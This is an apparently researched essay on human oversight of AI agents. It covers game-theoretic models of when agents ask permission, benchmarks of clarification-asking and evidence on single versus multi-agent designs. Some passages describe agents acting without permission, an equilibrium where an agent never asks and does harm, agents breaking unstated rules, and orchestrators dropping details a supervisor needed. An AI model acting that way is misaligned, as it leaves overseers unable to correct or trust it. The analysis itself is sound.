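If the agent always asks permission but can't describe the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So even an agent that shares the interests of a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without permission.

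The difficulty disappears if the agent can tell the user which code it has. The user then approves only the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But in some of their games, the agent defers less under the best strategy when it can send a limited message or when the human is told more.

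*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which an agent that learns people's values will shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that the human never requests a needless shutdown and that the agent knows everything the human has observed. Few offices could guarantee either, but an agent can include what it knows in its question. For example, the accounts agent could mention the two broken chairs and ask whether to pay for ten or twelve.

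### The Oversight Game

In the off-switch game, the human always considers the agent's request. In practice, a supervisor also has to decide whether to pay attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this decision too. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and an added control layer chooses whether to act or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

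| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts** | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, the human can't override an agent that hasn't asked. They chose this rule to represent systems that people can't stop in time, where safety depends on whether the agent asks.

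Their main theorem gives conditions under which the agent can't gain from acting more independently at the human's expense. The first condition is that each side's total expected reward splits into a shared part, Φ, and a private part that its own choices don't affect:

agent's total = Φ + a part that depends only on the human's choices

human's total = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's choices

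The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the private part of the human's payoff doesn't fall when the agent acts instead of asking. This means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

Suppose the agent stops asking at one particular point, and this raises its total. The human's choices haven't changed, so the agent's private part is the same, and the gain must have come from Φ. The human receives the same increase in Φ and, by the second condition, loses nothing from their own private part, so they are no worse off.

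The proof is sound, but its conditions are strict. The simplest way to meet them is to give both sides the same reward, for example −50 for an unsafe action, −0.1 for asking and −0.1 for overseeing. Ignoring effects on later steps, asking and overseeing are then worthwhile when the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2 / 50, or 0.4%. But when the rewards are identical, the theorem adds little, because anything that benefits one side obviously benefits the other. The hard part is specifying which actions are unsafe and getting the agent to pursue that reward, and Carey's objection applies again here.

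Overman and Bayati also prove that, if the human and the agent can avoid unsafe actions at all, some safe pair of strategies uses the least possible oversight. Neither side can then reduce the penalties for asking and overseeing any further by a safe change of its own. The rules also allow an equally stable bad outcome, in which the human always trusts and the agent never asks. Asking would then bring the agent a penalty of 0.1 and change nothing, and overseeing would do the same for the human, so neither side can do better by changing alone, even if the agent does harm at every step. An office where the clerk approves everything could end up in much the same position.

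Training led to the better outcome in the experiments. In one, an agent learned a route through a grid, and the researchers then put lava across it. At first, the agent asked about half the time, and the simulated human oversaw about as often. By the end, both rates had fallen to about 28%, and the rate of unsafe moves had fallen from about 15% to zero, although the simulated human could only make random safe moves.

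The other experiment used 144 everyday tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the human and oversaw 99.8% of the risky points. The researchers had designed the tasks so that oversight at those points always prevented harm. The results show that, with clear penalties and somebody reliable to answer, an agent can learn when to ask. The experiment didn't test whether a person would keep paying attention or would spot the problem.

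### Learning to defer

An agent can also learn from past cases which decisions to hand over, an approach known as learning to defer. If every error costs the same, the earlier test for handing a case to a person comes down to comparing the AI's chance of error on it, e_AI, with the human's, e_H, plus the cost of asking, c, measured in errors:

e_H + c < e_AI

Suppose the clerk gets 4% of invoices wrong, and each question costs as much as 0.02 errors. The agent should then ask about any invoice on which its own chance of error is above 6%. The agent doesn't know that chance, however, and has to rely on its confidence. Imagine three agents that each get 10 invoices out of 100 wrong but report their confidence differently:

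| Confidence the agent reports | Invoices handed over | Errors plus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every invoice | 100 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 60% on 20 hard invoices (8 errors) and 97.5% on the other 80 (2 errors) | 20 | 0.8 + 2 + 0.4 = 3.2 |
| 95% on the same 20 hard invoices and 97.5% on the other 80 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is accurate on average, but its reports don't show which invoices need checking. Another agent can tell hard invoices from easy ones but is overconfident about the hard ones, reporting 95%, so it never asks. A firm could correct this overconfidence by comparing the agent's past reports with its past results, but that wouldn't help with the first agent, because it gives every invoice the same score.

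The confidence-based rules that Shi and colleagues tested gained nothing on average, partly because the confidence scores were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. To defer well, an AI also needs a realistic estimate of how often the human errs on the cases that are hard for it. If the clerk gets 30% of the 20 hard invoices wrong instead of 4%, handing them over cuts total errors only from 10 to 8.4.

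### How often agents and users stop the work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how this division of decisions worked out among users of Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

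Anthropic interprets these figures as people moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, the same figures could arise if experienced users attempt harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The product also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

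Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude might have avoided some of those interruptions by asking.

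Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions to check its classifications because the sessions were private. They also note that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To test this, researchers need tasks in which they know what information is missing.

### Whether agents ask the right questions

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", such as a missing value, an ambiguous term or two contradictory requirements. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated human questions, but the simulated human supplies the missing information only if the question is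 about a blocker.

The researchers measured recall, the share of blockers the agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. Both matter, because an agent could find 80% of the blockers by asking 50 questions, but answering them all might take longer than doing the work. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed in at least one of three attempts, both when it had all the information and when it had to ask for what was missing.

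| Model and type of task | All information given | Had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
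| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

Completion rates were low partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to complete a task. An agent that finds each blocker 60% of the time will find all four only about 13% of the time. The researchers also selected tasks that agents almost never completed without asking, so the results don't show how often an agent would need to ask during ordinary work. The recall figures are more informative, and they show that every model missed more than 60% of the blockers on software tasks.

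The GPT models usually continued with a mistaken assumption and showed no sign of doubt. Claude's reasoning sometimes showed that it was stuck, but it submitted its work anyway, so noticing a gap and asking about it seem to be separate skills. Both may be trainable. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and its recall, precision and completion rate all improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though each type had only 30 test tasks.

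These models date from early 2026. A newer test from October, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that agents still rarely ask, and that some kinds of missing information are much less likely than others to prompt a question. The researchers made versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that runs the agent's loop), 20,160 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and kept to all the constraints, including any it hadn't been told about.

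| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that isn't told its goal usually fails to finish, and somebody will notice. If the constraints are left out instead, the agent finishes as often as before but breaks rules that nobody stated. It seems unfair to blame the agent for this, but the user has the same problem whoever is at fault.

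In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth they asked in 26.6%, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often an agent asks. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result for complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. The 3.2% figure implies that agents asked about missing constraints in roughly one run in 20.

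This is a milder form of Carey's problem. A missing rule gives the agent less reason to doubt than a missing goal does, because the task still looks perfectly clear. Better calibrated confidence may not help much, because the agent can be right that its plan will work and still not know that the plan is forbidden. This is another reason for people to state limits at the start.

A good question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and gave it back at different points in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. On one set of tasks that used a variety of tools, the share completed in at least one of three attempts was:

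| When the agent received the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal quickly loses its value, while information about inputs, such as which data source to use, stays useful until about halfway through the work. The evidence is convincing for goals but less so for inputs, because getting the answer after 30% of the work raised completion by only three points, in a small sample. On a set of software tasks, learning a missing constraint after 90% of the work still raised completion from 56% to 68%, perhaps because an agent can often change finished code to follow a rule.

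In 300 sessions on office tasks where agents could decide whether to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude halfway through, both too late for an answer about the goal to help much. Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, which seems harsh when every task was missing something, although agents could complete some of them anyway.

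Many gaps only become visible during the work, so an agent can't ask about everything at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent can avoid this problem by reading the relevant records before it changes anything. The accounts agent could read the invoice, the order and the delivery record, find the two broken chairs, and ask the clerk about them before it prepares the payment.

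## Which tasks suit one agent and which suit several

A single accounts agent that has read the invoice, the order and the delivery record can notice that the invoice charges for twelve chairs although two arrived broken. If three agents read one document each, the agent with the delivery record has to mention the broken chairs, and another has to recognize that they affect the bill. But three agents can read at the same time, and each keeps a short working record with little irrelevant information.

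### Long records and lossy handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026) express this tradeoff as a formula in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. Language models tend to make more mistakes as the record they work from grows, but information is lost when one agent hands work to another. Splitting a task helps when it avoids more mistakes than the handoffs cause.

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and each transaction adds 400. With c tokens in the record, the risk of failure at a step is:

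g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005 × c

At each step, g is −ln(1 − chance of failure), which is almost the same as the chance of failure when g is small. The chance of failure is about 5% by the 22nd transaction. If G is the sum of g over all steps, the probability that the whole ledger is correct is e^(−G).

Suppose that a new agent takes over after every five transactions, starting from a 300-token summary. Each handoff adds h to G. Anchan and Sen use h = 0.02, and the last column below shows the results for a value five times as large, h = 0.1. All of these values are invented.

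| Transactions | One agent | Relay, h = 0.02 | Relay, h = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% | 84% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 50 | 6% | 41% | 20% |

One agent is better when the ledger is short, or when it is moderately long and the summaries leave out too much.

Anchan and Sen then measured both effects for a real model on a ledger task and used the measurements to predict that a relay would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 steps. It did at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't test the predicted crossover, and they used only one model and one task.

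Even so, the result qualifies the idea that dependent steps call for a single agent. Each step in a ledger depends on the ones before it, but a short note can carry most of what the next agent needs. A single agent can also periodically summarise its own record and continue from the summary. This has the same drawback as a handoff but needs no second agent, so a long record isn't by itself a reason to build a team.

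### What 260 configurations showed

Kim and colleagues published the largest controlled comparison in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and in the four team arrangements described at the start, usually with three working agents. They used six benchmarks, but one model was no longer available for two of them, which left 260 configurations. They kept the prompts and tools the same throughout. The table shows average success rates, some of them calculated from the paper's reported percentage changes.

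| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
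| Crafting plans in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

Teams lowered the success rate by an average of 0.3% relative to a single agent. The effect ranged from a 70% decrease to an 81% increase, so the average is of little use for choosing a design.

Two of the recorded runs suggest why. In one, a single agent made a diorite (stone) wall by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks on the grid and crafting the wall. In the other, a centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent did anything useful.

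In the financial example, about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and then followed one lead after another, but its research stayed narrow. In the centralized team, one agent researched regulators and news, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The three agents could work without waiting for each other, and each found information the others lacked.

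Kim and colleagues conclude that how well a task can be broken into parts matters more than the number of agents. Their examples support this, but the formula they fitted to the results doesn't include a measure of it. Their complexity score for each benchmark is based partly on how badly teams did, so it isn't independent evidence of why teams did badly. The conclusion is plausible and agrees with other work, but their measurements don't establish it as a law.

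### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their formula, let P be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit of adding agents is then proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × P

This reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

There is a simple reason to expect some such threshold. Suppose that teamwork turns a share r of the single agent's failures into successes and spoils a share s of its successes. The team does better when r × (1 − p) is larger than s × p, where p is the single agent's success rate, so the break-even point is:

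p* = r / (r + s)

If a team corrects 20% of a single agent's failures but turns 25% of its successes into failures, teamwork helps only when the single agent's success rate is below 44%. If a careful orchestrator reduces the share of lost successes to 5%, that threshold rises to 80%. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a result of this form for agents that revise their answers after reading each other's. The threshold therefore depends on the team and the task, and need not be 45% everywhere.

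The evidence for the 45% figure in particular is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues report that the rule fitted 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and terminal work, but each score came from only 20 tasks and was uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. If every arrangement really succeeded 45% of the time, some single agents would score 30% by chance, and the best of four teams would almost certainly beat them. Other single agents would score 60%, and the best team would usually fall short. The rule would then seem to hold even though the arrangements were equally good.

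One of the larger benchmarks is an exception to the rule. The single agent succeeded on 62.9% of office tasks, and a decentralized team still did slightly better. The statistical support also weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The p-value for the term behind the rule (the chance of seeing a pattern this strong if none existed) rises from 0.004 to 0.105. Kim and colleagues support the rule with a different term that survives that test, but it shows only that every arrangement does well on the tasks where single agents do well. A single-agent success rate above 45% is a good reason to ask for evidence before adding agents, but too weak a reason to rule them out.

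Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on the web research benchmark. Moving from a single agent to the best team raised the score from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The models with lower single-agent scores gained more, as the rule predicts, though these are again the results of the best of four teams. The formula did less well. It predicted that single agents would score 52% with all three models and that the hybrid team would come first each time with 56%, but the hybrid team scored between 39% and 44% and never came first. Within the original benchmarks, the formula had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that weren't used to fit it.

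The formula's overall fit is also modest. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in held-out results. A much simpler version, using only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the elaborate measures of coordination add almost nothing to the predictions. Newer AI models have overtaken all of those in the study.

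### Coordination costs and error amplification

A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average. Independent teams took 58% more, decentralized teams 263% more, centralized teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues also describe these percentages as extra tokens, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply somewhat lower token use, from about 1.3 times a single agent's for independent teams to 4.8 times for hybrid teams.

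The study was designed to give every arrangement the same total computing budget, but these figures suggest that the limits matched more closely than the actual use. Extra computing could therefore explain part of the gain in financial analysis, but not the losses in crafting, where teams took more turns and still did worse.

Turns also increase faster than the number of agents. The researchers' fitted curve, with n agents, is:

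turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Extrapolating from small teams gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. These estimates show why a fixed budget leaves each member of a large team with little to use on the task.

Kim and colleagues add that tasks with many tools suffer more from coordination. This finding is shaky because it loses statistical significance once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.205). Also, a decentralized team did better than a single agent on the office benchmark, which had the most tools (16), while a centralized team's success rate was a fifth lower than the single agent's on terminal tasks, which had two tools. Dividing the tools among specialists might also work differently from giving a team the same tools as a single agent.

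The most striking number in the study is its "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, compared with 4.4 for centralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 7.8 for decentralized ones. It would be easy to conclude that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. They can't, because single agents already failed on 53% of tasks. The number comes from the traces, and it estimates how much extra work results from failures of coordination. The ratio of failed tasks is far smaller:

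task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, so their ratio is 0.63 / 0.534, or about 1.2. Kim and colleagues put the task-level range at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

The trace measure also did little to predict success. Its effect was not significant by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332), but it was significant in combination with the single agent's success rate. Each arrangement had one value for all benchmarks, so the regression used only five values and could hardly separate the effect of amplification from other differences between the arrangements.

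Independent teams still did worst on five of the six benchmarks, which supports having somebody check the results before combining them. But these teams were unusually poor at combining results, because the last step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.

### Teamwork or just more attempts

A single agent can answer a question many times while ordinary software picks the most common answer, and this can be a strong alternative to a team. Suppose five agents answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. They may beat a single agent that answers once, but they use far more computing, which the single agent could have used to answer many times.

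Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how many attempts would cost the same. With K agents, T rounds and r the share of each attempt's tokens that make up the answer:

equivalent attempts = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the total is 10 + 10, or 20 attempts. The second 10 accounts for reading the other agents' answers.

An audit of nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, suggests that matching budgets matters when comparing teams with single agents. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with a matched budget, such as several attempts by a single agent. In 53 of 123 cases where a team had beaten a single attempt, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several attempts. In one set of results covering 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single attempt scored 67.0%, a discussion among five agents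 scored 71.5%, and a vote among five attempts, which was cheaper than the discussion, scored 74.7%.

Voting works only when answers are easy to compare, as with five attempts at a sum. Five kitchen designs will all differ, so there is no majority to count. Many of the audited comparisons also use questions rather than long tasks with tools, so they provide weaker evidence about agents that search for information.

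Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages can't add information about the answer if all the agents start with the same information and none can look anything up. Messages may still help a model think, but giving one agent more time would too. This fits the two recorded runs, where the crafting agents all saw the same inventory and the financial agents found different documents. Agents with different evidence still have to mention what they know and use what they hear. When one open-weight model played several agents that each held part of the evidence, their discussion scored below random guessing among the four options.

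### Evidence from a factory and from small models

Few studies compare a single agent with a team of agents on a company's own work. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) does so at Westermo, which makes network equipment and tests its devices every night. When a test fails, engineers search several devices' logs for the cause. The researchers built a single agent and a team, both using the same model, data and tools. In the team, an orchestrator directed four agents, which fetched the test details, identified the devices, read the logs and wrote the report.

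The single agent and the team each ran 30 times on each of two real failures, 120 runs in all. The single agent took about 40 seconds per report and the team about 130, and the team cost roughly twice as much. The single agent's conclusions were more consistent from run to run. Six practitioners rated the single agent's report higher for one failure and the team's report higher for the other. One practitioner said the researchers could have shuffled the reports without anyone noticing.

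The study had only two failures and six raters, so it can't show that the designs are equally good. The team may also have started at a disadvantage, because the researchers developed the instructions for the single agent and then divided them among the team's agents. But the difference in time and cost is clear, and a firm in that position would need a reason to pay for the team.

The single agent used more tokens than the team, but most were repeats of earlier text, which the provider charges less for. The difference was even larger in *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), where a single agent used about four times as many input tokens because every request contained the instructions for all roles. Teams therefore don't always use more tokens, and a firm should compare the bills. In *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026),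 multi-agent workflows for five software tasks used 6.4 times as much energy as a single query to a model and took 6.1 times as long. They had the best average accuracy on only one of the tasks, finding security flaws.

Teams may help more when the models are small. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with a team built from a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The team had an orchestrator and three helpers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The single agents used the same tools directly.

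| Benchmark | Single agent, 8 billion | Team, 8 billion | Single agent, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks with tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (very hard questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The small team beat the single agent of the same size on all five and roughly matched an agent four times as large. To reach these scores, the orchestrator had to reason at length before acting. When it did, the size of the helpers hardly mattered. On GAIA, the team scored 23.0% with helpers of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0% with 8 billion and 23.6% with 32 billion.

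That suggests spending money on the orchestrator, but when Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams, a strong orchestrator with weak helpers did slightly worse than a weak orchestrator with strong helpers. The difference between the two results may depend on how much judgment the helpers need. Part of the small team's advantage may also come from better notes, because its orchestrator worked from an organised summary of earlier results, while the single agents reread their whole history at each turn. Żywot and colleagues didn't report results for a single agent with the same kind of summary.

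### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its results, which come from more than 200 traces of seven systems. The catalogue has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent disobeys the task's instructions or steps outside its role |
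| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask about something unclear |
| Verification | 21.3% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

The examples follow the wording in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the catalogue to its own agents.

These shares describe failures of teams, and the catalogue doesn't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks. A single agent can also disobey instructions, stop too early or accept a wrong result. Only the failures in the middle group generally require a second agent, and even one of those, failing to ask about something unclear, is common in single agents. So the catalogue is more useful as a checklist than as an estimate of how many failures teamwork causes.

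According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version of the study found that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough to solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's later conclusion that better models won't be enough either, since capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group. This is true of people, but better models could still greatly reduce failures such as ignoring an instruction.

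More failures appear when the agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds cases in which one agent never discovers what another can do, because each holds private information. It also describes the failure to ask for clarification as a more acute problem in these teams. In the accounts department, this would apply if the supplier's agent and the firm's agent had to agree on what to do about the broken chairs.

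### The developers' dispute

In June 2025, two companies that build agents published seemingly opposite advice within a day of each other. The first was Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) imagines asking a team of agents to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. One agent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario, another builds a bird that doesn't move like the original, and a third has to combine them.

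Giving every agent the full instructions doesn't solve this, because each agent also makes choices the instructions don't cover, such as the style of the drawings. Yan therefore recommended that agents share their full traces, and that developers by default avoid designs in which agents act without seeing each other's decisions. In practice, that usually means using a single agent.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported that a lead agent with helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

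Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% gain therefore doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, for example with several attempts or a better way to summarise its record.

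The two companies were also describing different kinds of work. Anthropic's helpers read web pages and reported back, and two agents can read the same page without interfering with each other. Yan's agents wrote parts of one program, so their choices had to fit together. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks were a poor fit for teams of agents.

Both have since revised their advice, and their positions are now closer. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) recommends starting with a single agent. It describes companies that spent months building a team of agents and then found that better instructions for one agent worked as well. It recommends several agents when irrelevant material clutters the record, when parts of the work can proceed in parallel, or when specialists would handle tools or conflicting instructions better. It says a team usually uses 3 to 10 times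 as many tokens as a single agent.

Its most useful advice is to divide work by the information each agent needs. If separate agents plan, write and test a piece of software, all three need the reasons behind the plan. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a team divided this way used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Westermo's team divided a single investigation into stages in much the same way, which may be why it cost more without clearly doing better.

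In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (April 2026) reported that Cognition now uses several agents but lets only one of them write, while the others advise or review. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. It works best when it starts without the writing agent's record, because a shorter record helps it notice problems. This is an exception to the earlier advice to share everything. Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large jobs among others, but Yan still considers loosely organised swarms of agents "mostly a distraction".

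Both companies sell agents and give few details of their tests. Yan doesn't report how many of the reviewer's warnings were false, or how many bugs the writer would have found by checking its own work from a fresh start. But each company has published advice that would lead customers to use fewer agents, and this advice is more credible because it goes against the company's interest if it charges by the token.

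### A procedure for choosing

The evidence supports starting with one agent and adding others only to fix a problem that somebody has observed:

1. Write down the goal, the limits and the test of success. If that isn't possible, find the person who can settle them before adding agents.
2. Run one agent on a sample of real tasks, and record its success rate, cost and time. If the results are good enough, stop there.
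3. Give the single agent the budget that a team would use. Let it summarise its record, work for longer or, if answers are easy to compare, make several attempts and vote.
4. Read the failures. If the agent lacked a fact that only a person knows, more agents won't supply it. If it ran out of room or searched too little, a team may help.
5. Divide the work where the least information has to cross. If the message would need to be nearly as long as the record, keep the work together.
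6. Let several agents read, but have one make the changes that must fit together, and check the results before combining them.
7. Test the team on the same sample, count the time people spend on review, and keep the team only if it does better.

Matching ninety invoices to their orders is a well-defined task. The firm pays once for each delivery, and a clerk can check a sample of the agent's matches. If one agent handles the first thirty invoices correctly but makes more mistakes later, the likely cause is the long record it has built up, so the firm could start a new agent for each batch.

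Invoices should be divided among the agents by supplier instead of by date of arrival. If a supplier sends the same invoice twice, both copies then go to the same agent, which can detect the duplicate without messaging the others. Because the agents can work independently, an orchestrator would have little to do and would add cost. An agent that finds broken chairs still leaves the decision about them to the clerk.

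Renovating a kitchen is an intricate task, and at step 1 the household hasn't settled the goal. One agent should hold the plan, measurements and budget, because a change to one affects the others. Helpers can look up worktops, building rules and the dates when fitters are free, then each report back in a few lines, but only the main agent changes the plan. Before anyone orders anything, a reviewer starting without the earlier history can check whether the cupboards fit the walls.

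The household has to choose between the larger table and the cheaper floor once it sees the first costs. Kim and colleagues didn't include people in their experiments, so their results don't show how a person's answers affect the choice between one agent and several. A single agent can add an answer directly to the record that guides every later step, while a household using several agents also depends on the one that hears the answer to pass it on.

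## Where a human can see and stop a team of agents

A person supervising a single agent has one record to read and one process to interrupt. With a team, what that person can see and stop depends on how the agents are connected. Information can get lost on its way to the agent that needs it or back to the person in charge.

### Human access in the four arrangements

The table compares the four arrangements described at the start, assuming that the builder has added no special tools for oversight.

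| Arrangement | What reaches the human | Whom the human can question | Where the software can hold work | What happens if one agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The merged results | Each agent, about its own part | At each agent's tools and before the merge | The others carry on, and one part is missing |
| Centralized | The orchestrator's summary | The orchestrator | At the orchestrator and at each agent's tools | The orchestrator may reassign a worker's task; if the orchestrator stops, workers may still finish theirs |
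| Decentralized | The answer the agents agreed on | Any agent, though none is in charge | At each agent's tools | The others may take over its task |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator's summary, without the side conversations | The orchestrator | At the orchestrator, except for side conversations, and at each agent's tools | The orchestrator or another worker may take over its task |

An orchestrator gives the person one place to ask about progress, change the goal, and hold work before it goes out to the other agents. But the person learns only what the orchestrator passes on. If a worker reports that a supplier wants payment into a personal account, and the orchestrator shortens this to "supplier found", the person has no reason to ask about it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how agents should hand work to each other, adds that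 a central orchestrator is a single point of failure and can become a bottleneck.

Weber describes how agents without an orchestrator may coordinate through a shared message board, votes or auctions. A person can read the board, but there is no step where all the work comes together and somebody could check it. The builder has to add one, for example by holding every purchase until a person approves it. The hybrid arrangement can be misleading because it has an orchestrator and so looks supervised, even when two workers settle something between themselves without going through the orchestrator.

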